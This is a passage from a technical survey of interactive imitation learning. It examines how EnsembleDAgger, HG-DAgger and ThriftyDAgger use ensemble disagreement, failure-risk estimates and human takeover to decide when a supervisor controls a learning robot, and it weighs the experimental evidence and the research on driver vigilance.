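| Networks agree and are right | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0002 | Robot |
| Proposals are scattered | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.076 | Supervisor |
| Networks agree and are wrong | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0002 | Supervisor |

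The average is 0.5 in every row. For the scattered proposals, the deviations from it are −0.4, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.38, and dividing by five gives 0.076, well over the limit. The average matches the supervisor's action only because the errors cancel, and they may not cancel in the next state. The discrepancy rule alone would leave the robot in control. So would DropoutDAgger with its HalfCheetah settings, because three of the five proposals are within 0.3 of the supervisor's action, exactly the 60% it requires.

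In the last row, the networks agree closely, but they all steer the wrong way. Their proposals are identical to those in the first row, so no calculation could distinguish the two situations without also using the supervisor's action.

Both thresholds apply to squared quantities, so they allow larger deviations than their values suggest. A τ of 0.2 allows the average to differ from the supervisor's action by up to 0.45, and a χ of 0.02 allows a standard deviation of about 0.14. The doubt estimate is also noisy in a small ensemble. If the outputs are normally distributed, the variance of five outputs typically differs from that of a very large ensemble by about 60%, and the variance of ten outputs by about 44%.

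Ideally, the limit on discrepancy would tighten gradually as doubt increased. Menda and colleagues tried a limit inversely proportional to doubt but settled on two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret. The paper gives no procedure for choosing these thresholds, although HG-DAgger later learned a doubt threshold from the moments when a human took over. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, also considers the doubt threshold hard to set, since nobody knows in advance how much the networks' outputs will differ.

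### From unfamiliar to dangerous

Disagreement between networks is at best a sign that a state is unfamiliar. To use it as a safety signal, Menda and colleagues rely on a chain of assumptions:

1. The supervisor avoids failures and rarely goes near them, so a state unlike those in the demonstrations is more likely to be close to a failure.
2. Doubt is high in unfamiliar states and can therefore stand in for closeness to failure.
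3. Keeping the robot's action close to the supervisor's limits the probability of failure.
4. Close to a failure, the robot's action needs to be closer to the supervisor's.
5. The permitted discrepancy should therefore shrink as doubt increases.

The first assumption is plausible for driving, since a careful driver keeps some distance from walls. An empty car park is an exception because it is unfamiliar to a policy trained on motorways but hardly dangerous, though a needless request there takes only some of the supervisor's time. A state that is familiar but dangerous is a more serious exception.

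They also assume that the supervisor mostly has one preferred action in each state. If a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, some networks may learn to go left and others right, so doubt is high even though either choice is fine. Worse, networks trained on squared error may all learn the average of the two and agree on driving straight into the obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a related difficulty for monitors that compare a robot's successive plans. Plans made just before and after the robot commits to one way of doing a task often differ greatly, even when nothing has gone wrong.

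### The pendulum tests

Menda and colleagues first tested the two rules separately on a simulated pendulum. Its state is just an angle and a speed, so they could plot every state in which a rule let the robot act. They call these states the permitted set. The supervisor was a mathematical control law designed to bring the pendulum to rest at a target position. The supervisor's torque was limited, so from some states even it could not succeed. The robot policy was an ensemble of ten networks.

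A rule can look safer because it seldom lets the robot act. In the first test, Menda and colleagues therefore adjusted χ and τ before each round so that both rules let the robot act in the same share of the possible states. They increased that share each round as the policy gathered more data.

Under the doubt rule, the permitted states clustered around those already in the training data. The robot moved the pendulum to the edge of this region, where the supervisor took over and supplied labels from just beyond it. The policy soon learned to stabilise the pendulum from a much larger set of starting states than under the discrepancy rule, and no run entered a dangerous state.

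The discrepancy rule let the robot act in a scattered set of states. Far from the data, the robot's learned policy sometimes matched the supervisor's control law by chance, and the rule let the robot act near these matches, some of which were in dangerous states. Elsewhere the rule was too strict. It rarely let the robot move the pendulum away from the supervisor's usual path, so the new data were hardly more informative than further demonstrations.

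The second test kept the thresholds fixed, as an engineer would in practice, for six rounds and 30 repetitions. Menda and colleagues used χ = 0.001 for the doubt rule and tried both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 for the discrepancy rule. A run failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the supervisor could no longer bring it to the target. The doubt rule had no failures and produced the better robot policy. Both versions of the discrepancy rule had failures, and the stricter one had fewer but learned more slowly.

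If a round had no failures in 30 repetitions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The fixed thresholds also made the comparison less even than in the first test, because the discrepancy rule's permitted set was many times larger than the doubt rule's. Some of the difference in failures may be due to the robot acting in fewer places under the doubt rule. That cannot easily explain why the robot learned more under that rule, though, since a more restrictive gate would normally make its training data more like plain demonstrations.

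### HalfCheetah

The second environment was HalfCheetah again, with 18 observed quantities and six numbers in each action. The supervisor was a policy trained by reinforcement learning to run as far as possible. The robot policy was an ensemble of five small networks. Each of the seven training rounds added one run of at most 100 steps to the data.

Menda and colleagues tested five values of χ between 0.02 and 0.5, five values of τ between 0.2 and 5.0, and five pairs that combined them in order from strictest to loosest. They measured each setting 100 times, scoring both the robot policy alone and the robot and supervisor together under the gate. Both scores were totals over the seven rounds, so a policy that improved early scored higher than one that reached the same level late.

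A looser threshold generally helps the robot policy learn but lowers the combined score, because the robot makes more of its own mistakes. Across this whole trade-off, the doubt rule achieved more learning than the discrepancy rule for the same loss in the combined score.

The results for the two rules together were less clear. Menda and colleagues wanted to show that combining them improves the trained policy and makes the combined system safer. The combined system's score did improve in every case, as expected, since the robot had to pass two tests instead of one. The robot policy was slightly better than with the doubt rule alone at τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, but not consistently so. These experiments are stronger evidence for measuring doubt than for EnsembleDAgger's full rule.

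HalfCheetah also had no strict measure of safety. The combined score is based on distance, so a runner that falls over and one that runs slowly can both score badly. Menda and colleagues treat a high combined score as a sign that the system avoided states that could be considered failures. This is reasonable, but a rare and serious failure could barely lower the average.

The supervisors in both environments were programs. EnsembleDAgger uses the same thresholds to start and end an intervention, so control may switch as often as it does with SafeDAgger. The experiments did not measure how often control switched, and they do not show whether a person could work with this gate.

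### How often the supervisor has to act

Menda and colleagues say the method uses queries efficiently because the supervisor "only needs to be queried if the doubt rule is satisfied", but this is wrong for the combined rule.

| | Combined rule | Doubt rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt is at most χ | Supervisor's action needed to measure discrepancy | Supervisor's action not needed |
| Doubt is above χ | Supervisor's action needed because the supervisor takes over | Supervisor's action needed because the supervisor takes over |

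If doubt is low in 90 of 100 steps, the combined rule requires 100 supervisor actions and the doubt rule requires 10. When doubt is high, the combined rule can skip calculating the discrepancy, but this saves little computation and doesn't reduce the supervisor's effort.

Even the doubt rule alone doesn't reduce queries to the supervisor, because the paper's training procedure adds the supervisor's action to the data for every state visited, whoever was in control. An engineer could keep only the labels from the supervisor's own turns, as SafeDAgger does, but the robot policy would then train on less data than in the experiments and might learn more slowly. Menda and colleagues say that reducing queries within a run was not their aim.

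A program can easily supply an action at every step, but a person would have to steer continuously, and their labels would be as poor as under DAgger. Kobayashi says that in EnsembleDAgger the supervisor provides an action at every step. He adds that a gate no longer reduces a person's workload if it requires that person's action to check whether the robot is safe.

The doubt rule is therefore more useful for starting an intervention and the discrepancy rule for ending one. ThriftyDAgger later used the two signals this way.

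### Whether disagreement predicts failure

Without the discrepancy rule, the robot's safety depends on doubt being high when the robot is about to fail. Recent studies of imitation policies disagree on how often this happens.

The most encouraging result is from laboratory robotics. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of up to 15 networks to lift a vial, move it to another instrument or insert it into a rack. Each network trained on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations. A rule-based program took over from the robot policy when a network's proposals kept differing from the others'. The takeover required at least eight readings over the threshold in a window of nine or ten steps (about a fifth of a second), in more than two parts of the action.

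Variance was clearly lower in successful runs than in failed ones. The alarm had an F1 score of 0.87 to 0.91 across the three tasks. This score combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. Raising an alarm in every run would score 0.67 if half the runs failed. In simulation, switching to the backup program raised the success rate of a five-network ensemble on the moving task from 63.7% to 98.3%. With 15 networks, success at inserting vials rose from 42% to 68%. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the backup program succeeds by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching at the right time.

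The alarm also missed failures. A vial could sit slightly wrong in the rack without pushing the variance over the threshold, and the backup program sometimes couldn't correct it afterward. Switching did not reduce dropped and tipped vials on the insertion task as it did on other tasks. Disagreement tended to be highest near the end of this task, even though every demonstration ended at the rack, so a threshold based on successful runs probably had to be set high.

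*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) found almost no relationship between disagreement and failure. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy from different random seeds to pick a particular sweet from a cluttered table, then tested whether the variance of the copies' actions could identify unsafe states in 480 runs. The variance had an AUROC of 0.525, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe state has a higher variance than a randomly chosen safe one. When the policy failed in situations similar to its training data, the copies tended to output the same wrong action, as in the last row of the steering example.

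Ahmed and Begum used the ensemble as a baseline for their own monitor, which scored 0.999. Their monitor had learned from about 500 simulated runs, around 40% of them failures, whereas the ensemble had seen no failures. This made the comparison uneven, but it does not explain why the ensemble did barely better than guessing.

The difference between the two studies may come from how they built their ensembles. Training each network on a different quarter of the data probably produces more varied mistakes than changing only the random seed. The robots' inputs may also matter, since Jones and colleagues gave their networks the exact positions of the objects, while Ahmed and Begum's policy worked from camera images. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

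A threshold can also be so high that the signal hardly ever triggers. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains a policy using a reward based on the variance of a separate ensemble. The reward is negative when the variance exceeds a level it rarely reaches on the demonstrations. For policies that draw their actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps the actions within fixed limits, the variance often stayed below that level and the reward was almost always positive. A gate with the same threshold would rarely have triggered a request for help, whether or not the robot needed it.

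Young also proves that disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains. If the right answer depends on a hidden fact that the training data contain no information about, the best prediction is a compromise between the possible answers, and with enough training every network may learn the same compromise. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368. This result applies when the training objective determines a single best prediction even for the unfamiliar case. Robot policies trained on a fixed set of demonstrations are usually closer to the linear example, in which the networks still disagree because part of their starting weights remains after training. Still, high doubt is much stronger evidence that the robot needs help than low doubt is that the robot is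 right.

### Familiar states that are dangerous

The main objection to EnsembleDAgger, which Menda and colleagues raise themselves, is that it treats familiar states as safe. They point to "bottleneck" states, where the supervisor must often pass close to danger to complete the task.

If a robot car has to drive through a narrow gate on every lap, the demonstrations will contain many images of the gate, so the networks will agree closely on how to steer there and doubt will be low. The doubt rule will then leave the robot in control, however far its steering is from the supervisor's, even though a small error there would make the car hit a gatepost.

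The discrepancy rule can catch such an error only if τ is small enough, but a limit that small would be needlessly strict on the open road. Low doubt cannot justify loosening the limit, because the gate may be just as familiar as the road. The combined rule also needs the supervisor to steer all the time, which is the work the rule was meant to save. ThriftyDAgger instead adds a separate estimate of the risk that the robot will fail to complete its task.

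## HG-DAgger: letting the human decide when to take over

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) leaves every takeover decision to the supervisor, who can see that a narrow gate is dangerous even if the robot's networks agree on how to steer through it. Kelly and colleagues kept EnsembleDAgger's ensemble but did not use it to decide who drives. Their main reason was that people give poor labels while sharing control with a robot.

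### Why sharing control spoils the labels

Under DAgger, human drivers feel that the car responds late or not at all. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research that found people were sensitive to small delays and gradually changed their behaviour to cope. The robot may then copy habits that people have only when sharing control.

Drivers may also overcorrect. A pilot trying to steady an aircraft can make it swing back and forth by repeatedly correcting too far. Pilots who know that an automatic system is altering their inputs often respond more strongly, and the pilot and the system then work against each other. Even two controllers that would each keep a vehicle stable on their own can make it unstable if control switches between them in certain patterns.

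Kelly and colleagues did not test these effects separately. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, 2016) had already studied what happens when people label a robot's actions without feedback. They call this robot-centric sampling, because the robot's policy determines which states people label. In human-centric sampling, the person operates the robot, as in behaviour cloning.

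Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more human-centric demonstrations and 40 robot-centric ones. For the robot-centric ones, they watched videos of the robot at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. With 60 demonstrations each, the human-centric policies succeeded about 60% of the time and the robot-centric policies about 40%.

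Five of the students then operated the robot again and tried to reproduce their own actions on the labelling screen. The correlation between their actions and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. These labels were unreliable, but they may not explain the whole gap in success. The robot's early mistakes also took the arm to places where it had to back up or turn sharply, and such movements are harder to learn. The study does not separate the two causes.

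The disadvantage disappeared when a program acted as supervisor. Across 100 random grid worlds, robot-centric sampling did better when the policy was too simple to copy the supervisor, and the two kinds of sampling did equally well when the policy was more flexible. They still did equally well when the program gave random labels 30% of the time, presumably because random errors average out. A person's errors may be systematic, and more data would not remove systematic errors.

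Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, a robot goes through three forks, and its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". Left is better, but in a quarter of the demonstrations the robot goes right at the first fork by chance, and the supervisor then goes right twice more because that is the best choice from there. If the first demonstration is one of these, two of its three labels are "right". The robot then always goes right and receives the same three labels every time, so it never recovers. The robot has a one in four chance of learning the wrong policy from a single demonstration but, by the same calculation, only about a 1 in 2,400 chance from ten. This is a good reason to start with many demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does.

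### How HG-DAgger collects its data

HG-DAgger lets the robot policy get into trouble by itself but records labels only while the person has full control.

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and an ensemble of networks trains on the recordings.
2. The robot policy acts while the supervisor watches. If the supervisor judges the state unsafe, they take over.
3. The supervisor keeps sole control until they choose to hand it back. In the test car, turning the steering wheel took control and pressing a button returned it.
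4. The system records the supervisor's actions together with what the robot observed. It also logs the ensemble's doubt at the moment of each takeover.
5. The new labels join the earlier data and the ensemble trains again. Steps 2 to 5 repeat.

Kelly and colleagues write the gate as a function g(x), which is 1 if the state x lies outside a "permitted set" of safe states and 0 otherwise. No formula defines this set, because it consists of whatever the supervisor considers safe. The data from one round are

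D = { (o, a) : g(x) = 1 }

where o is the robot's observation and a is the supervisor's action in state x.

HG-DAgger discards the data recorded while the robot is in control. This loses useful information, because a supervisor who leaves the robot alone is probably satisfied with what it is doing. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a later system, Sirius, that treats takeovers as evidence of how much people trust the robot and weights its training data accordingly.

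Kelly and colleagues describe Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy (2009) as the closest earlier method. Like HG-DAgger, it lets the person take over at will, but the robot can also request a demonstration when its confidence is low. HG-DAgger leaves out such requests because they could bring back the frequent switching it is meant to avoid.

### A doubt threshold from the takeover log

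Besides a trained policy, HG-DAgger produces a threshold for judging where that policy is likely to drive badly. A car's action has two parts, steering and speed, so Kelly and colleagues combine the ensemble's variance for each into one number:

doubt = √[ (steering variance)² + (speed variance)² ]

The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the doubt values in the takeover log. Late takeovers are the most relevant because by then the policy resembles the finished one, but the average must also include a reasonable number of values.

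Suppose the supervisor takes over eight times, at doubt values of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. τ is the mean of the last quarter of these values, 0.08 and 0.06, so it is 0.07. In a new state with a steering variance of 0.03 and a speed variance of 0.04, doubt is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, so the state counts as safe. A state with a doubt of 0.12 counts as unsafe, though it would count as safe if τ were the mean of all eight values, 0.17.

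The supervisor in this example took over at a doubt of 0.06, which is low enough to count as safe under the threshold. Because τ is an average of the doubt at takeovers, some of those takeovers, often about half, will nearly always have a doubt below it. A gate with this threshold would not have requested help in those cases. People also need time to notice a problem and react, so the logged values come from slightly after the trouble began. If doubt rises as the car gets into trouble, that delay makes τ too high.

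### The driving experiments

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, each in a random lane. The robot car had to weave between them. Its policy received only the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels. Each method then added 2,000 labels per round for five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because its policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations. Every policy drove through the same eight simulated layouts. For a given number of labels, HG-DAgger's policies had fewer collisions and left the road less often, and they improved more steadily. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues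 suspect that perceived lag had begun to affect the drivers' labels.

The schedule for β, the probability that the human's action controls the car at each step, fits this explanation. It started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so it was 0.52 in the fourth round and 0.44 in the fifth. At those values, control switches between human and robot about every second step, compared with every fourth step in the first round. The frequent switching made this version of DAgger hardest on the driver in the same rounds in which its results got worse.

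The results are also per label rather than per hour of human attention. A supervisor who is in control a tenth of the time must supervise 20,000 steps to provide 2,000 labels, whereas DAgger gets a label from every step. Because the experiment did not include SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger, it cannot show whether it is better for the human or the robot to decide when the human takes over.

To test the doubt threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy in random states on either side of it.

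| | Start inside the estimated safe set | Start outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.607 | 7.533 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.607 | 12.092 |
| Average length of a departure | 1.63 seconds | 3.74 seconds |

Doubt predicted poor driving. Collisions were about 12 times as frequent outside the set as inside it, and road departures about 20 times as frequent. The size of the gap is less certain. Collisions and departures were equally numerous inside the set, and there may have been only a few of each. The starting positions ranged up to six metres either side of what seems to be the middle of a six-metre road, so some of the starts outside the set may already have been off the road. A simple check of the car's position would have detected those.

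In another test, Kelly and colleagues mapped doubt across 40 random layouts and compared the maps with the free space on the road. The learned threshold was close to the best value on every measure they used, while a moderately higher threshold classified dangerous areas as safe. None of these experiments used doubt to decide who drove. Kelly and colleagues suggest using it in future to switch from the trained policy to a more cautious controller.

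The HG-DAgger paper also reports training and testing policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The table covers five obstacle layouts.

| | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares the distribution of steering angles with a human driver's, and a lower value means more human-like steering. Kelly and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to give the results much statistical weight and regard them mainly as a reason for further tests. The published rates imply that the behaviour cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. DAgger had one collision and one departure and HG-DAgger had none, but this is too little data to establish that HG-DAgger is safer. Its advantage over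 behaviour cloning is a little more convincing. If both policies were equally likely to leave the road, the chance that all six departures would come from behaviour cloning is one in 64. That calculation assumes the departures were independent, and a single difficult stretch may well have caused several.

### Watching for a failure that gives no warning

The main objection to HG-DAgger is that the supervisor has to watch continuously and react in time, with no alert from the system. Research on people who supervise automated cars suggests how hard this is.

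*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested a very similar situation. Twenty people supervised a simulated car that steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. In every 15-second trial, the steering developed a fault without warning, and the driver had to notice the drift and take over. In half of the trials, drivers also had to listen for particular letters. Without that task, they always took over before the car left its lane. Across all trials, the car left the road nine times, or about 0.25% of the time.

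These drivers knew that a fault was coming. Mole and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how drivers would do in other conditions. If a fault would carry the car out of its lane in two seconds, the model predicts that drivers respond too late in 1.3% of cases, or 4.4% with the listening task. The researchers consider such figures a lower bound for real roads. Drivers who do not expect to take over are roughly one second slower, and in the researchers' examples of a bend on a rural road and one on a motorway, a further one-second delay would lead to lane exits in more than 75% of failures.

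Attention also fades over time. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of people monitoring partly automated cars. Drivers generally responded to emergencies more slowly than when they drove themselves, and more slowly the longer they had been monitoring, although some measures showed no clear change. In vigilance research more broadly, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and it is worse when the events to watch for are rare. A human supervisor may therefore become less reliable at deciding when to take over as the robot policy improves, because failures become rarer and the supervisor has less to do.

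Other studies are consistent with this. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that people who had slept as usual felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and dozed off more often when supervising a car than when driving it. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of 32 drivers in a simulator stayed in their lane when the automation reached its limits in a bend.

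A request from the system would help, but people do not respond to requests instantly either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers take far longer than average. Professional test drivers can be much faster, and *Autonomous Vehicles* gives averages of 0.83 seconds after the alert for Google's drivers and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz's. An HG-DAgger supervisor may be just as well trained but has to notice the problem first.

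All this evidence comes from cars. A robot arm folding a shirt moves slowly and can usually stop without harm, so a delay of a second or two matters much less, and the supervisor's boredom is probably the greater problem.

### Dangers missing from the robot's observations

Kelly and colleagues defend a human gate by noting that a person has much information that the robot policy lacks. In their own road tests, they had to interrupt some runs because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area. The policy's inputs described only the car itself, the lane and the simulated obstacles, so a pedestrian would not have changed them. Each network in the ensemble would have proposed the same action with or without the pedestrian. Doubt would therefore have stayed the same, and adjusting the threshold would not have helped the system detect the pedestrian.

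The supervisor's better view can also damage the training data. If the supervisor swerves to avoid a pedestrian who is missing from the policy's inputs, the recording contains the swerve but not its cause, and the policy may learn to swerve on an empty road. The supervisor can prevent this by deleting such recordings, or the engineer can give the policy inputs that include pedestrians.

### Human gating in current robots

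Human gating remains common in robot manipulation, including in some of the most capable systems. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The model learns from corrections collected with human-gated DAgger and also from its own attempts. A second network estimates how much each action helped or hurt the robot's progress, and the policy trains on all the data with that estimate as an extra input. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues go beyond corrections because imitation alone can at best match the demonstrations. The full method more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Since corrections are only one part of the method, these results do not measure how much human gating contributed.

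*SOP* (2026) applies HG-DAgger itself to a fleet of robots that share one policy. The robots send their experience to a central computer and receive an updated policy within seconds or tens of seconds. The stated reason for using HG-DAgger is that people correct the robot in difficult states it actually reaches, which takes less effort than operating it throughout. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. If every robot needs its own supervisor, though, a larger fleet finishes training sooner without saving many hours of human work.

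*DexPIE* (2026) gives another reason for human takeover, which applies to reinforcement learning. If the robot receives a reward only when it completes the task, an untrained policy may almost never receive one. A person who takes over can guide the robot to some early successes.

Taking over can be awkward when a robot has many joints. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, a display helps operators match their pose to the robot hand's before they take over. The system then moves the hand from its last command to the operator's over two seconds to avoid a sudden jump, but it records the operator's command as the label throughout. For those two seconds, the operator has only partial control and the label differs from what the hand does, which is the problem HG-DAgger was meant to solve.

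*BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of giving either one exclusive control. This conflicts with the argument for HG-DAgger, unless unpredictable switching spoils the labels and shared control does not. With blending, the operator's input always has some effect, so the operator gets steady feedback.

The most frequent complaint is still that a person must monitor the robot constantly. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) and *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) both raise it, and the latter adds that this requires one expert per robot. The force-aware method instead requests a takeover when the measured contact force differs from the force it predicted, so that one person can supervise several robots. *UniIntervene++* trains a separate agent to decide when to intervene, choose the correction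 and return control. It keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, so someone still has to watch.

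## ThriftyDAgger: asking for help in unfamiliar or unpromising states

ThriftyDAgger (2021) requests a takeover when doubt is high, as EnsembleDAgger does, or when a separate network predicts that the robot will probably fail. Hoque and colleagues added this prediction, which they call risk, to catch failures in bottlenecks where doubt is low because the states are familiar.

### Familiar places where the robot still fails

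In the simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, one bottleneck is the point where the ring is just above the cylinder. Every demonstration passes through it, so the robot's uncertainty tends to be low there, but if the gripper is slightly off, the ring can wedge against the cylinder's side. Hoque and colleagues also cite bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it.

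SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger predict the discrepancy, but this doesn't solve the problem because they apply the same threshold whether the gripper is crossing empty space or closing on the ring.

Hoque and colleagues' project page shows an example of each trigger from early in training. In one episode, the robot misses its grasp and ends up in an unfamiliar situation, which raises its uncertainty above the threshold. In the other, the ring starts in an awkward position that the weak early policy is unlikely to handle, and high risk triggers the takeover.

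### How the system measures doubt

The robot policy is an ensemble of five networks. Each trains on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw from the supervisor's data that can include the same example more than once. A sample as large as the original data contains about 63% of the distinct examples on average, so the networks learn from noticeably different data.

An action in the ring task consists of five numbers: three for movement, one for rotation and one for the gripper. ThriftyDAgger calculates the variance of each number across the five networks and then averages the variances:

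doubt(s) = (1/d) × Σ Var(aⱼ)

Here d is the number of components in an action and aⱼ is the j-th component. If the variance is 0.06 for rotation and 0.01 for each of the other four components, doubt is 0.10/5 = 0.02.

Doubt would also be 0.02 if the networks disagreed mildly about every component, with a variance of 0.02 for each. The average can therefore hide strong disagreement about a single component. This matters in a narrow insertion, where a wrong angle is enough to make the robot fail.

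### How the system estimates risk

A further network, Q, estimates how likely the robot is to complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy, π. Risk is one minus this estimate for the action the robot policy proposes:

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

To train Q, the system needs a target value for each recorded step. Let G(s) be 1 if the task is complete in state s and 0 otherwise. The target is

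G(sₜ) + (1 − G(sₜ)) × γ × Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Training minimises the squared difference between Q(sₜ, aₜ) and a target, which reinforcement learning researchers call a Bellman target. The target is 1 if the task is complete. Otherwise, it is the network's estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ that makes distant success count for slightly less. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from completed states to the states that lead to them.

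Suppose two recordings start with the same action from the same position above the cylinder. In one, the ring slides on smoothly and the estimate for the next state is 0.9. In the other, the ring catches on the edge and the estimate is 0.2. With γ close to 1, the targets are close to these estimates. The squared error is smallest at their average, 0.55, so the risk is 0.45.

Hoque and colleagues used γ = 0.9999. At that value, a success 100 steps away still counts for 0.99, so if the estimate is accurate, risk is very nearly the probability of failure.

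The equation comes from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which estimates the probability of a violation, such as hitting a wall. An attempt ends when a violation occurs, so a violation can count only once, and with γ = 1 the value is exactly the probability of a violation. In Recovery RL, a second learned policy steers the robot back to safety when this probability is too high. ThriftyDAgger uses the equation to estimate the probability of success instead, and a person takes the place of the second policy.

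That replacement leaves a gap, because the published formula never sets a target of zero for a failed attempt. If the ring is firmly stuck, the next state is the same as the current one, and the target is 0.9999 times the network's existing estimate. Each full update then lowers the estimate by only a hundredth of a percent. An engineer could fix this by setting the target to zero when time runs out, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

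Hoque and colleagues argue that Q only has to separate clearly risky states from the rest, which requires less accuracy than choosing actions does. Their way of setting thresholds supports this, since it depends only on how the states rank by risk. The estimate for a stuck ring can be much too high as long as the estimates for promising states are higher. But if the ranking is wrong, changing the requested rate won't correct it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also notes that the method depends on accurate estimates of both doubt and risk.

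### Starting and ending an intervention

While the robot is in control, the system calculates doubt and risk at every step and starts an intervention if either is high. The supervisor then acts, and the system records each action as a label. The robot regains control only when the true discrepancy and the risk are both low.

| Test | Signal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start if | Doubt is high | The (1 − α) quantile of doubt over states the robot has visited |
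| Or start if | Risk is high | The (1 − α) quantile of risk over the same states |
| End only if | Discrepancy is low | The average discrepancy over the supervisor's states, after training |
| And | Risk is low | The median risk over states the robot has visited |

The person chooses α, the requested rate of interventions. After each episode, the system retrains the robot policy on all the supervisor's labels and recalculates the thresholds.

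Q is a learned network, so its estimates may be meaningless in states unlike its training data. Combining the tests compensates for this. In an unfamiliar state, high doubt starts an intervention whatever the estimated risk. During an intervention, a small discrepancy is evidence that the robot is back in a familiar state, where the risk estimate is more trustworthy.

The average of the ensemble's proposed actions can be close to the supervisor's action even when its members disagree widely, so a small discrepancy doesn't prove that the state is familiar. ThriftyDAgger doesn't consider this disagreement when ending an intervention, so the robot could regain control in such a state and request help again one step later.

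About half of the states the robot has visited fail the risk test for ending an intervention, so interventions are long. On the ring task, the supervisor performed 4,153 actions in 84 interventions, an average of about 49 each.

### What a requested rate of 1% means

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and α is 0.01. The doubt threshold is then the 99th percentile of the doubt values, and the risk threshold is the 99th percentile of the risk values, so 10 states lie above each threshold.

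The total depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the same 10 states have both the highest doubt and the highest risk, the gate would trigger in 10 states, or 1%. If no state belongs to both groups, it would trigger in 20, or 2%. If doubt and risk were independent, the expected total would be 19.9, close to the maximum. To keep the total at or below α, an engineer could set each threshold at the (1 − α/2) quantile, which leaves five states above each.

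In the ring experiment, where the requested switching rate was α = 0.01, or 1% of steps, Hoque and colleagues report that doubt caused a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. They describe both figures as approximately within the budget, but the total is 1.94%, almost twice the requested rate. The results table lists 84 interventions in 5,847 steps under robot control, or about 1.4%. This may be lower than 1.94% because steps on which doubt and risk were both high could count in both percentages.

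The actual intervention rate can differ from the calculated one. High-risk states often follow one another, and ten in a row lead to only one intervention because the supervisor takes over at the first. The thresholds are also based on states the robot has already visited, and an updated policy may reach different ones.

α limits how often interventions start, not how long they last. In the ring experiment, the supervisor was in control for about 42% of all steps, although the requested rate was 1%. Hoque and colleagues justify limiting the number of interventions by pointing to cases where handovers take most of the supervisor's time. If handovers are quick, a 1% limit is a poor measure of the supervisor's workload.

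Choosing a rate is still easier than choosing thresholds for quantities such as variance, which have no obvious scale. People can also adjust the rate to their availability. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators are on duty.

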